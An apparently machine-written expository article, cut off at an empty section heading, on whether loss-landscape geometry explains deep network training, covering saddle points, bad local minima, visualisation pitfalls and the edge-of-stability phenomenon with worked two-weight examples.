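# Whether the geometry of loss landscapes explains what deep networks do

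## What a loss landscape is and what it is asked to explain

A loss landscape is a picture of how a neural network's error depends on its weights. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an animal. Its weights, also called parameters, are adjustable numbers that affect the output, and training is a search for weights that make the outputs good. In the picture, each setting of the weights is a location, the error at that setting is the height of the ground, and training moves downhill. Older texts call the landscape an error surface.

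Researchers have used loss landscapes to explain why training works at all, why trained networks can handle data they weren't trained on, what those networks compute, and even what future AI systems could or could not become. Judging these explanations requires a few definitions and one small example.

### From network to landscape

A network consists of units called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The architecture specifies how many neurons there are, how they are connected and which nonlinear function they use. Once the architecture is fixed, only the weights can change, and together they form one long vector θ.

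The loss L(θ) is a single number for how badly the network does on its training data. It is usually an average over the training examples,

L(θ) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ),

where m is the number of examples, xᵢ an input, yᵢ the desired answer and ℓ the penalty for one example, for instance the squared difference between the network's output and yᵢ.

If one weight changes a little and the others stay put, the loss rises or falls at some rate. The gradient ∇L is the list of these rates, one per weight, and the opposite direction is the one in which the loss falls fastest. Gradient descent takes repeated small steps that way:

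θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)).

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Computing the gradient over millions of examples is slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small batch of data at each step. *The Loss Landscape* points out that this makes the term "landscape" ambiguous, because each batch has its own landscape, which changes the surface at every step. The usual solution is to define the landscape as the loss over the whole training set. That surface stays fixed, and SGD uses a noisy estimate of its slope.

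The path that training takes depends on the optimizer as well as the landscape. Engineers mostly train language models with Adam or Muon, which reshape the gradient before taking each step. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) lists why these methods beat plain SGD among the field's open problems.

A critical point is a place where the gradient is zero, so gradient descent stops there. The shape of the surface nearby depends on its curvature, which is described by the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, with one entry for each pair of weights. The Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues κ₁, κ₂, … measure how much the surface bends up or down along each. Moving distances d₁, d₂, … along those directions from the critical point changes the loss by about ½(κ₁d₁² + κ₂d₂² + …). If every eigenvalue is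 positive, each small move raises the loss and the point is a local minimum. A local minimum is bad if much lower loss exists elsewhere, and researchers feared getting stuck in one for decades. If some eigenvalues are positive and others negative, the point is a saddle point, like a mountain pass. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, which measures the curvature in the direction where the surface bends upward most.

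### A landscape with two weights

Take a network with one input x, one neuron in the middle and one output, and leave out the nonlinear function. The first weight turns x into w₁x and the second turns that into w₁w₂x. The network should output its input. With a single training example, x = 1 with answer 1, and half the squared error as the penalty, the loss is

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)².

The gradient's entries are (w₁w₂ − 1)w₂ for the first weight and (w₁w₂ − 1)w₁ for the second. Suppose training starts at (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is 0.281. Both entries are −0.375 there, so a step with learning rate 0.1 raises each weight to 0.5375, and the loss drops to 0.253. Further steps move the weights towards (1, 1), where the loss is zero.

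But (1, 1) is only one of infinitely many solutions. Both entries of the gradient are zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1, that is, at every point (a, 1/a) with a ≠ 0. These minima form a hyperbola, with one branch where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. The only other critical point is the origin, where the loss is ½.

The Hessian has w₂² and w₁² on its diagonal and 2w₁w₂ − 1 off the diagonal. At the origin, the diagonal entries are 0 and the others are −1, so the eigenvalues are +1 and −1 and the origin is a saddle. One can also check this without matrices. Along the line w₁ = w₂ = t, the loss is ½(1 − t²)², which falls as t moves away from zero, while along w₁ = −w₂ = t it is ½(1 + t²)², which rises.

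At a minimum (a, 1/a) the diagonal entries are 1/a² and a², and the other two are 1. The determinant is then zero, so one eigenvalue is zero (it belongs to the direction along the curve, where the loss does not change), and the other equals the sum of the diagonal:

sharpness at (a, 1/a) = a² + 1/a².

The sharpness is 2 at a = 1 and 100.01 at a = 10, yet the network computes the same function at both points, returning its input x unchanged. The difference in sharpness matters only when someone changes the weights. Adding 0.1 to the second weight raises the loss to 0.005 at (1, 1) and to 0.5 at (10, 0.1).

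The same holds for losses other than the squared error. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, treats any loss l that depends only on the product of two weights. The minima again lie along a hyperbola, and the sharpness at each is l″ times the sum of the squared weights, so it has no upper limit. Large networks can also have different weights but the same outputs if they use ReLU, a common nonlinear function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves such a network's outputs unchanged (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017, *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*).

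The example has two weights but needs only one to fit the training data exactly. A model with more weights than it needs for this is called overparameterised. The extra weight is why the settings with zero training error, called perfect fits, form a curve and not a single point. Many studies of image classifiers use overparameterised networks, but present language models may well not be overparameterised. The larger English models in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) have 350 million weights and went once through 7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is twenty tokens per weight. Results about perfect fits may not apply to models like these.

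### Why pictures of large landscapes mislead

If a network had only two weights, its loss could be drawn as a surface, with the loss as height. Modern networks can have hundreds of billions of weights, so the familiar images of jagged peaks and smooth valleys are two-dimensional slices. To make one, Li and colleagues start from a trained network θ*, pick two random directions u and v in the space of weights, and plot L(θ* + αu + βv) over a grid of values for α and β. They also scale each direction to the size of the network's weights, because otherwise the harmless rescaling described above would change how sharp the plot looks.

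A random slice through a loss landscape can make a saddle look like a minimum. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, show that the curvature in a random slice reflects, on average, the sum of all the Hessian's eigenvalues, so a minority of downward directions doesn't show up. They trained ResNet-56, an image classifier with 855,770 weights, and found that the smallest and largest eigenvalues at the end of training were −16.4 and 5007.9. The opposite signs mean the point is a saddle, but in random slices it looked like the bottom of a bowl. On an artificial surface with 1,000 upward directions and only somewhat fewer downward ones, about 0.5% of 10,000 random slices revealed the saddle.

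It is less clear how much this matters. Li and colleagues had warned that a bowl in the plot does not prove there is a bowl in the full space. They also checked the eigenvalues and found that, over large parts of the smooth-looking plots, the negative curvatures stayed below 1% of the size of the positive ones. The ratio in Böttcher and Wheeler's ResNet-56 is about 0.3%, so the two sets of measurements are compatible. But following even weak downward curvature can lower the loss substantially. In DenseNet-121, which has about 7 million weights, Böttcher and Wheeler moved along the most negative direction and found a training loss less than a tenth of the lowest value in the random slice. The lowest point they found this way had a large loss on test images, so a lower training loss does not always mean a better network.

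Plots of the training path can also mislead. In a space of many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular. For a network the size of ResNet-56, a formula that Li and colleagues cite gives a typical cosine of less than 0.001 between them, so a random slice captures almost none of the movement during training. Plotting the two directions in which the weights moved most works much better, and captured 40% to 90% of the variation in the path in their experiments. But *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) proves that a purely random walk in many dimensions also traces smooth, regular curves when plotted this way, so a tidy curve shows little about training. Researchers can also try random directions until a slice looks attractive and publish only that one, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out.

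With a billion directions available, it is hard for a barrier of high loss to separate two points, because a path around it can use any of those directions. Intuition from physical landscapes, where mountains can enclose a valley, therefore misleads even without a plot.

### Four questions

In the two-weight example, a network with zero loss gives the right output for x = 7 as well as for x = 1, and it is obvious how. In a large network, a low loss doesn't guarantee the right output on new inputs or show how the network computes it, yet arguments about the landscape often shift between these issues. There are four separate questions, and each needs a different kind of prediction.

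- Why does training succeed? An answer would predict, before the run, whether a given architecture, set of starting weights and update rule will reach low loss, and how quickly. It would have to cover the failures too. Li and colleagues could not train a 156-layer network without skip connections, which are links that carry a signal past a layer. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe an experiment in which the same network trained or failed to train depending on one parameter of the random distribution that supplied its starting weights.

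- Why does the result work on new data? This is generalisation, performance on data that training did not use. An answer would predict the error on such data. Low training loss cannot be the whole explanation, because networks can also fit images with random labels, where there is nothing to carry over to new cases. Something must make training favour some perfect fits over others, and researchers call it the inductive bias.

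- What does the trained network compute, and how will it behave? An answer would predict its output on particular inputs, including ones unlike the training data, and ideally the internal steps that lead there. The loss is one average over many examples, which leaves plenty of room for differences in everything else.

- What could future systems become? An answer would predict the abilities or goals of networks that nobody has trained yet. Such a network may have a different architecture, different data and a different loss, and so a different landscape. Anyone who argues from present landscapes owes a reason why the relevant feature carries over.

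Simon and colleagues make a related division, comparing the study of training dynamics to physics, the study of mechanisms inside a trained network to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. Loss landscapes fall under physics, which they place farthest from psychology.

### A known rule and an unpredicted result

Oddly, all four questions concern a system whose parts are all known. Whoever trains a network has the architecture, data, loss and update rule in code, and can record every weight and gradient during training. Still, nobody can work out from the code and data what the network will do without training it and looking. Simon and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that "the central challenge is not *opacity*, but *complexity*." The parts interact through nonlinear dynamics in an enormous number of dimensions, and the data have resisted any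 simple description.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that predictions about a neural network are limited by how much people can work out from its equations. The network is itself mathematics and code, so there is no gap between the equations and the object, as there can be in physics.

Even in much simpler cases, we can know a rule without being able to foresee its result. Stein and Raidl give the example of repeatedly replacing x with 4x(1 − x). After ten rounds, starting at 0.51 gives 0.530, while starting at 0.52 gives 0.996. They do not claim that network training is this erratic, and they think the exact starting weights matter less than the distribution they come from. But training does involve feedback. In the two-weight example, the slope for w₁ includes w₂, and the slope for w₂ includes w₁. In a large network, each weight's next step can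 depend on all the other weights, which are also changing.

In *ArchitectureIQ*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) directly measured how well machine-learning researchers and language models predict training results. They wrote 500 questions, each with a synthetic dataset and three complete training recipes, and asked which recipe would score best on test data. They kept only questions where the same recipe won in all ten random repetitions, so luck in the starting weights could not decide the answer. Random guessing would get 33% right. Ten researchers answered 50 questions each and averaged 51%, and the best of them reached 66%. The best language models reached about 76%, and letting models reason for longer improved their scores little.

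That is well above chance, so the results are somewhat predictable. But when Ren and colleagues changed only the dataset and the best recipe changed as a result, the models' accuracy fell to between 46% and 50%. Across all such pairs of questions, the models changed their choice in only 6% to 23% of cases. They had learned which recipes tend to do best, but were much worse at predicting how a recipe and a dataset interact. Choosing the best of three scores is also far easier than predicting what a network will compute.

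Researchers disagree about how far this can improve. Stein and Raidl trace the difficulty to feedback and to sensitivity to the starting weights and the training data. Removing these would change how networks learn, so they suspect that part of the difficulty is permanent. They call it "opacity", by which they mean a lack of understanding despite full access, so their disagreement with Simon and colleagues over that word is mostly about its definition. Simon and colleagues expect laws for coarse averages, much as the gas law gives a pressure without following any molecule. They call the theory they hope for learning mechanics, though *Quick paper review* describes their paper as more a manifesto than a neutral assessment. Even Simon and colleagues expect such a theory to be too low-level to settle, on its own, what the computations inside a network mean.

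## Local minima and saddle points

Fear of bad local minima was long one of the main reasons to doubt that neural networks could handle large problems. Large networks turned out to train well anyway, and researchers have since offered several explanations, some of them flawed.

### The case against hill-climbing

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pressed the objection in 1988, in a new edition of their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. The original is mostly a mathematical study of what simple networks can represent, and its chapters on learning cover only networks in which the last neuron alone learns. According to the essay *reading perceptron book*, the 1988 edition repeats the 1972 printing and adds a prologue and an epilogue spelling out the lessons Minsky and Papert thought readers had missed. By then researchers were training networks of several layers with backpropagation, an efficient way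 of computing the gradient. Minsky and Papert replied in the epilogue that this was still hill-climbing, with the hill turned upside down, and that hill-climbers get stuck on minor peaks. They expected such methods to get worse as problems grew, so success on toy problems did not reassure them.

A year later, Sontag and Sussmann (1989) proved the objection for a tiny case in *Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima*. Many researchers had believed that a network without hidden neurons (neurons between the inputs and the output) could not have bad local minima. The paper's counterexample is a single neuron with four weights and a threshold, which is treated as a fifth weight. The neuron's output follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. It is trained on 125 examples, whose inputs and answers are all either 1 or −1.

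The construction uses two groups of examples that pull the weights in opposite directions. In the first group, five input patterns appear 15 times each and their exact opposites once each, all with the answer 1. The neuron's output for a pattern is always minus its output for the opposite pattern, so it cannot fit both, and the best compromise favours the majority. The second group is one more pattern, repeated 45 times. Because the S-shaped curve levels off, once the neuron is badly wrong about these 45 examples, small changes to the weights barely affect their error. Near the first group's compromise, they therefore add an almost constant amount to the loss, and the minimum there remains. If each example had a bowl-shaped penalty instead, the combined loss would have a single minimum. With the numbers in the proof, the total squared error at this minimum near the first group's compromise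 is about 199, compared with 125 when every weight is zero.

Sontag and Sussmann acknowledged that real problems might not behave like this. If so, they added, it was even more urgent to find out which features of real problems explained the difference.

Many researchers preferred to avoid the risk of poor local minima by using models with convex losses. A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, and then every local minimum is also a global one. Support vector machines, a popular type of classifier, have a convex loss. In his 2007 talk *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, LeCun complained that his field had caught "convexivitis" and was giving up better models for the sake of guarantees. On one set of cluttered photographs, a support vector machine misclassified 43.3% of the test images, while a convolutional network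 (a non-convex model that applies the same small filters all over an image) misclassified 7.8%.

LeCun showed that even a network with one hidden neuron has saddle points and flat spots in its loss landscape. He said that gradient descent is unreliable in small networks, especially those of just the right size for the problem, and advised making the network much larger than necessary. Large networks gave very consistent results across runs, and he thought that many of their local minima were equivalent, so it did not matter which one training found. He was relying on experience without a theory to explain it, and he told his audience that when theory and evidence disagree, the theory is wrong.

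### Why high critical points should be saddles

In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) drew on a theory from physics to argue that people should have been worrying about saddle points rather than local minima. At a local minimum, no direction may curve downwards. This condition is hard to meet in a landscape with a million dimensions, because a single downward direction is enough to turn the point into a saddle.

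Their main support was a result by the physicists Bray and Dean (2007) about random landscapes, where chance determines the heights but nearby points have similar heights. Bray and Dean found that the share of directions that curve downwards at a typical critical point rises with the point's height. In many dimensions, almost all critical points follow this pattern closely. Nearly all critical points far above the global minimum are therefore saddles, and nearly all local minima are close to the global minimum in height. If the loss landscapes of neural networks are similar, local minima with high loss should be extremely rare.

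A popular, simpler version of the argument relies on a calculation that is wrong even for random matrices, and that would tell us little about networks if it were right. In this version, each of the N eigenvalues of the Hessian is positive with probability ½, so all of them are positive with probability 2^−N, which is effectively zero for a million weights. Dauphin and colleagues come close to this when they point out that half the eigenvalues of a large random matrix are positive, and that picking only positive ones becomes exponentially unlikely.

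In the standard model of a random symmetric matrix, the eigenvalues are not independent. For a 2×2 matrix, let t be the average of the two diagonal entries, d half their difference, and b the off-diagonal entry. The eigenvalues are t + √(d² + b²) and t − √(d² + b²), so the square root term separates them. The model treats t, d and b as independent, mean-zero normal variables with the same variance. Both eigenvalues are then positive with probability (2 − √2)/4, or about 15%, compared with 25% if their signs were independent coin flips.

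The gap grows enormously with size. Dean and Majumdar, in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, treat the eigenvalues as charged particles that repel one another along a line. Forcing them all onto the positive side means squeezing the whole crowd into half the space, and the cost involves every pair of particles. For large N, the probability that all eigenvalues of a real symmetric random matrix are positive falls roughly as

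exp(−0.2747 N²),

where the constant is (ln 3)/4. For N = 1,000, coin flips give about 10^−301, while the exponent here gives something like 10^−119,000. (Corrections proportional to N are significant, so the formula is no use for small matrices.)

So the coin flips greatly understate how rare minima would be if Hessians were random matrices of this kind. This is a reason to doubt the premise, because the calculation would rule out good minima as well as bad ones, yet a smooth loss that reaches its lowest value somewhere has a minimum there, however many dimensions it has. Bray and Dean avoid this problem because in their landscapes the odds that a critical point is a minimum depend on its height. The eigenvalues at a critical point follow the usual random pattern, but they are all shifted up at low points and down at high ones. At the global minimum, the shift is large enough to make every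 eigenvalue positive. The claim worth testing is therefore about the relation between height and downward directions, which the 2^−N estimate leaves out.

A network's Hessian also has structure that a random matrix lacks, because it comes from a particular architecture and particular data. In the two-weight example of the previous section, one eigenvalue is exactly zero at every minimum, which has probability zero in the random model. More dimensions do not guarantee a direction that lowers the loss. Safran and Shamir proved in 2017 that certain two-layer ReLU networks with 6 to 20 hidden neurons have bad local minima no matter how many inputs, and therefore weights, they have. These minima exist even though another network of the same size generated the answers, so a perfect fit is possible. In their experiments, training often ended in such minima, but much less often when the network had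 a few more hidden neurons than necessary. This fits LeCun's advice better than it fits an argument from dimension alone.

Finally, counting critical points does not show where descent will go. The two-weight example has infinitely many minima and only one saddle, at the origin, yet training that starts at (0.5, −0.5) moves straight towards the saddle because each step shrinks both weights by the same factor. Training from (0.5, −0.49) also moves towards the origin at first, but later moves away from it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the loss in this second run stays within 0.01 of ½, its value at the saddle, for about 17 steps and takes 50 steps in all to fall below ¼, compared with two steps from (0.5, 0.5).

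### What Dauphin and colleagues measured

Dauphin and colleagues tested whether critical points with higher loss have more downward directions in networks. They trained small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with every image shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. They searched for critical points with Newton's method, which uses the curvature to jump towards a place where the gradient is zero. It moves towards saddles as readily as minima, so it is useful for collecting saddles but trains networks poorly. For MNIST, they ran 100 searches from points near the path training had taken and 100 from near randomly chosen weights. For CIFAR-10, they started from networks saved during training.

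In the small networks, the share of downward directions at a critical point rose with the error, as in the random landscapes, and the points lay close to a curve. The eigenvalues also shifted in the predicted direction, but their distribution did not exactly match that of a random matrix, and a great many were close to zero. Many of the searches began near the path of training, so the sample may not represent the rest of the landscape.

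If saddles are common, they should slow training. Near a saddle, a gradient step in each direction is proportional to the curvature in that direction, so gradient descent leaves very slowly where the surface bends downwards only slightly. Dauphin and colleagues designed a method that divides each part of the step by the absolute value of the curvature, which lengthens the steps in the flatter directions and keeps them pointing downhill. They tried it on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. After SGD stalled at an error of 1.0, they switched to their method and the error fell to 0.57, below the previous best of 0.69.

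This is consistent with a saddle, but the same rescaling also speeds up progress along a gently sloping valley floor with no saddle. Their experiment with a recurrent network that reads text one character at a time gives evidence more specific to saddles. There too, SGD stalled and the new method lowered the error sharply, and the resulting solution had fewer negative eigenvalues. A version of Newton's method that does not exploit downward curvature had little success from the same point, so downward directions probably played a part in that case.

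### Proofs for simplified networks

Measurements on small networks cannot rule out bad minima in general, so theorists have tried to rule them out by proof. Their proofs have relied on assumptions that do not hold for real networks.

Choromanska and colleagues (2014) made the link to random landscapes explicit. The output of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input multiplied by the weights along it, if every ReLU on the path is on. Choromanska and colleagues assumed that paths are on at random, independently of the data, and that each path has its own independent random input. They also fixed the overall size of the weights. Under these assumptions, the loss has the same form as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physicist's model of many magnets with random interactions. The mathematics of that model was already known. In a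 large network of this kind, nearly all local minima have losses in a narrow band just above that of the global minimum.

LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, had experience that suggested the same conclusion. But in a real network, thousands of paths start at the same pixel and share its value, and the image itself determines which ReLUs are on. The paper's assumptions remove this dependence on data, which is what makes a network useful. In 2015, Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous posed doing without these assumptions as an open problem.

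Kawaguchi (2016) made far weaker assumptions about the data but studied a much simpler network. In a deep linear network, as in the two-weight example, the neurons have no nonlinear function, so each layer just multiplies its input by a matrix. Under mild conditions on the data, and with squared error as the loss, Kawaguchi proved that for any depth and width, every local minimum is a global one and every other critical point is a saddle. The landscape is not convex, so non-convexity alone does not produce bad minima.

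Depth makes the saddles harder to escape. With two weights, the Hessian at the origin has an eigenvalue of −1, and the loss falls along the corresponding eigenvector. With three weights, the loss is ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)² and every second derivative at the origin is zero. The origin is still a saddle, since the loss falls if all three weights increase together, but the Hessian can't be used to find that direction. Gradient descent is also slower near the origin. With a learning rate of 0.1 and every weight at 0.1, the first step raises each weight by about 0.01 in the network with two weights and 0.001 in the one with three. Kawaguchi proved that saddles whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue occur in linear networks with more than one hidden layer.

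Whether training meets such saddles depends on the starting weights. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) found a sharp transition in very wide deep linear networks. If the random starting weights are larger than a certain scale, which depends on the width, training begins very close to a global minimum and far from any saddle. If the same network starts with smaller weights, training begins close to a saddle and far from any global minimum. However, a deep linear network can only compute a linear function, so these results describe a landscape whose lowest loss is no better than a one-layer linear model's.

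Another group of proofs keeps the nonlinear functions and makes the layers extremely wide. Their main tool is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. It is a table K with one entry for each pair of training examples. The entry measures how much a small step that raises the network's output on one example also raises it on the other. Let e be the list of errors, output minus desired answer, on all the examples. If K stays fixed during training and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, each step of gradient descent turns e into

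e − ηKe.

When all the eigenvalues of K are positive and the learning rate η is small enough, repeating this update shrinks every error to zero. Proving that the whole landscape has no bad minima is then unnecessary, because training provably never goes near one.

K stays almost fixed in a wide network because no weight has to move far. Suppose the output is the sum of aᵢbᵢx over m hidden neurons, divided by √m, with every weight starting at 1 or −1 and the positive and negative products cancelling. Changing each weight by about 1/(2√m), or 0.0005 with a million neurons, is enough to raise the output for x = 1 from 0 to 1.

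This is also why these networks are a poor model of practice. If the weights barely move, each hidden neuron responds to inputs almost exactly as it did before training, so the network keeps its random initial features and only learns a good way to combine them. Practical networks learn their features, and LeCun preferred them to models with a convex loss for that reason. He remarked in 2007 that a very large first layer does not need training at all. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2019) tested predictions about tangent kernels on a range of architectures. The predictions may apply to some simple networks, but they failed for practical ones, and in ResNets (networks with skip connections) the trend was the opposite of the one predicted.

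Other proofs about the landscape itself cover networks with more realistic features. *On the loss landscape of a class of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that, for one class of overparameterised networks, a continuous path leads from any point to a loss arbitrarily close to zero without the loss ever increasing. Training therefore never has to pass through higher loss to get near zero, but gradient descent is not guaranteed to follow such a path.

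### Building a bad minimum

Goldblum and colleagues asked whether ordinary networks have bad minima. One kind is easy to make using biases, the trainable constants that neurons usually add to their weighted sums. If the biases in a layer are low enough, every ReLU in it outputs zero for every training image, so small changes to that layer's weights and biases don't affect the loss, and training cannot start.

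The more interesting construction by Goldblum and colleagues starts with the best linear classifier for the data. They set the weights of a deep ReLU network to reproduce this classifier, with biases so high that every ReLU receives a positive input for every training image. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the whole network is linear on these images. It stays linear under small changes to the weights, so no small change can improve on the best linear classifier. The network is therefore at a local minimum, although it could do far better with other weights. They proved that fully connected ReLU networks of any depth inherit the local minima of linear models in this way.

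They then tried it on CIFAR-10. The linear classifier had a loss of 1.57 and labelled 40.53% of the test images correctly. From the usual random start, the deep network's loss fell from 4.60 to 0.0061. From the constructed start, it fell only from 1.5702 to 1.5699. The smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian was positive at the end, as it should be at a minimum.

Starting with large biases can also get a network stuck, as copying a linear classifier can. When Goldblum and colleagues added 20 to the biases of an ordinary initialization, training ended at a loss of 2.33, and when they drew the biases at random between −50 and 50, it ended at 2.32. A network that gives all ten classes the same probability has a loss of 2.30, so neither network learned anything useful. Biases between −10 and 10 led to a poor loss, 0.22, only when SGD ran without momentum, a common addition that keeps the weights moving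 in the direction of earlier steps.

These bad minima are extremely sharp. The largest eigenvalue at the constructed one was about 113,600, compared with 24 after ordinary training. Goldblum and colleagues suggest that such minima take up little of the weight space, which would help explain why training seldom ends in them, though they did not measure the volume. They conclude that bad minima are more common than researchers had believed, and that training usually avoids them because people have spent years tuning starting weights and optimizers. This partly answers Sontag and Sussmann, because it suggests that training on real problems avoids bad minima partly because of how people set it up, and not just because of the problems themselves.

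Skip connections also change the landscape, but the guarantees for them are weak. *Are ResNets Provably Better than Linear Predictors?* proves that a residual unit, a stack of layers with a skip connection around it, has no local minimum worse than the best linear predictor. This result covers only one such unit, and *Are deep ResNets provably better than linear predictors?* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2019) takes a step towards extending it to several. The 2019 paper also gives datasets on which every local minimum of a fully connected ReLU network is no better than the best linear predictor. But matching a linear predictor is a low standard. On CIFAR-10 it would permit a loss of 1.57, the value at which the constructed network got stuck.

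### Straight lines and flat saddles

If bad minima exist but training from a normal start rarely reaches them, the region that training passes through matters more than the landscape as a whole. To examine that region, Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) trained a network, drew a straight line from its starting weights to its final ones, and computed the loss at points along the line. For a variety of networks, the loss fell smoothly from one end to the other, with no significant barrier.

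That makes it hard to believe that training had to get around a series of obstacles, at least in those networks. But one can draw the line only after training has found its endpoint, and a smooth line does not mean that training was easy. In the two-weight example, the start at (0.5, −0.49) ends up close to (1, 1), and the loss falls all the way along the straight line between these points, with no sign of the saddle that held up gradient descent for dozens of steps.

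Peyré (2026), in *Training (very) deep ResNets*, describes a residual network in which both facts are visible at once. It is linear and simple enough to solve exactly. It has no bad local minima, but its saddles become extraordinarily flat as it gets deeper. Peyré credits the analysis to Raphaël Barboni. In the network, each of the L blocks adds a correction to its input, scaled by 1/L. If all the blocks share one adjustable number z, each multiplies its input by 1 + z/L, so eight blocks multiply it by

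(1 + z/8)⁸.

Here z is a complex number, which represents stretching and rotating in the plane. Peyré's plot for depth eight shows eight minima with zero loss arranged around a single saddle at z = −8, where every block outputs zero. Even at z = −7, the product is only about 0.00000006, and changing z a little hardly affects it. Gradient descent that starts there has almost no slope to follow, although no barrier separates it from a perfect fit. Starting at z = 0, where every block passes its input on unchanged, avoids this problem.

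Practical ResNets differ from this model. Peyré points out that many do not scale their corrections by 1/L, and that independent starting weights need not settle into a smooth pattern from layer to layer as depth grows. In *What Extra Euler Steps Reveal About Residual Networks*, Grimalt (2026) tested the smoothness of trained image classifiers. Splitting each block into 128 small steps reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, so each block acts like a short stretch of continuous motion. But blending the weights of neighbouring blocks lowered accuracy by between 8 and 23 points, so the blocks do not join up into one smooth motion. When the nine blocks of one stage shared a single set of weights, the stage became smooth and accuracy fell by only 1.40 points. The solvable case therefore resembles networks that people can build and train, though not standard ones.

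### What this explains about training

These findings partly explain why training succeeds, the first of the four questions. Bad local minima exist, but training seldom ends in one when networks have more weights than they need and start from well-chosen initial weights. Making a network larger has tended to help, contrary to the old objection that bad minima would become a greater obstacle as networks grew. Nobody has proved this for the networks people use. The theory also does not predict which new architectures will train well or how long training will take, and gradient training fails on some tasks for reasons unrelated to local minima.

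It leaves the other three questions open. Networks can fit random labels too, so an easy descent is not evidence that the trained network will generalize to new data. It also does not explain why training usually finds a perfect fit that generalizes.

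## Step size, curvature and the path of training

Well-chosen starting weights keep training away from bad minima, but training can also fail because its steps are too long. Each step then overshoots the bottom of a valley by more than the one before, and the loss grows rapidly. A textbook formula gives the longest safe step. Neural network training routinely exceeds this limit and still reduces the loss, and researchers can now explain in some detail how this happens.

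### The longest stable step

Take a loss of ½Sx², with one weight x and the same curvature S everywhere. The gradient is Sx, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

x(t+1) = (1 − ηS)x(t).

Suppose the step size η is 0.1. If the curvature S is 5, each step halves the weight's distance to the minimum at zero. If S is 15, each step takes the weight across the minimum to a point half as far away on the other side. If S is 21, the weight also crosses the minimum but lands 10% farther away each time. Each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηS, which reaches −1 when S = 2/η, so descent converges if the curvature is below 2/η and diverges if it is above.

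With many weights, a quadratic loss splits into a separate one-weight problem along each eigenvector of the Hessian. Training diverges if the curvature along any one of these directions is too high, so the limit applies to the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness.

In the two-weight example, the sharpness at the minimum (a, 1/a) is a² + 1/a². A learning rate of 0.1 allows a sharpness of up to 20, so descent can settle at any minimum with a between about 0.22 and 4.47. That includes (1, 1), where the sharpness is 2, but not (10, 0.1), where it is 100. Even when descent starts right next to that minimum, at (10, 0.101), the error w₁w₂ − 1 goes from 0.01 to −0.09, then 0.81, then −7.3, and the weights soon diverge.

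### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked sharpness while training neural networks. They computed every gradient from all the training data, so there was no noise from random batches. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and learned to classify 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. They used a learning rate of 0.01, for which the textbook limit on sharpness is 200. The sharpness climbed to that limit, a trend they call progressive sharpening. Once it passed 200, the weights began swinging back and forth along the sharpest direction, a little farther each time, just as they would on a quadratic. After about 215 steps of this, the loss jumped.

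On a quadratic, the loss would have kept growing, but in the network it came down again and continued to fall over the long run, with many bumps, while the sharpness stayed at or slightly above 200. They named this regime the edge of stability. The learning rate sets the level of the sharpness. When they cut the rate from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run, the sharpness started rising at once and stopped only at the new limit of 300.

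They saw the same pattern in fully connected and convolutional networks with several nonlinear functions, in deep linear networks, and in a small Transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) trained on text. With standard momentum, the limit is higher, at (2 + 2β)/η, where β is the momentum setting, and the sharpness rose to that limit and levelled off.

Very small steps would avoid all this, but they would make training extremely slow. When VGG, a standard image classifier, was trained along gradient flow, the path that infinitely small steps would take, the sharpness rose from about 6 to 2,228. To stay below the limit throughout, the learning rate would have to be under 0.0009, and training would need at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, training took 329 steps. A traditional rule of thumb, repeatedly resetting the learning rate to 1/sharpness, also did worse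 than keeping the rate at its initial value, because the rule keeps shortening the steps.

Textbook theory did not predict this. Many proofs that gradient descent converges assume that the sharpness stays below 2/η along the whole path, so they do not cover networks trained at practical learning rates. But in 2018 Wu and colleagues had noticed that the sharpness at the end of training was close to 2/η, and in 2020 Jastrzębski and colleagues had more or less conjectured the whole pattern from experiments with small batches.

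The pattern has exceptions. Sharpening is weaker in very wide networks, in shallow ones and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, the sharpness tends to drop near the end of training. With small random batches, which nearly everyone uses in practice, the sharpness doesn't settle at any value one can calculate from the learning rate. Larger steps and smaller batches still lead SGD to regions of lower sharpness, so the 2/η rule looks like a special case of a more general effect nobody has fully worked out.

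### Why the loss does not explode

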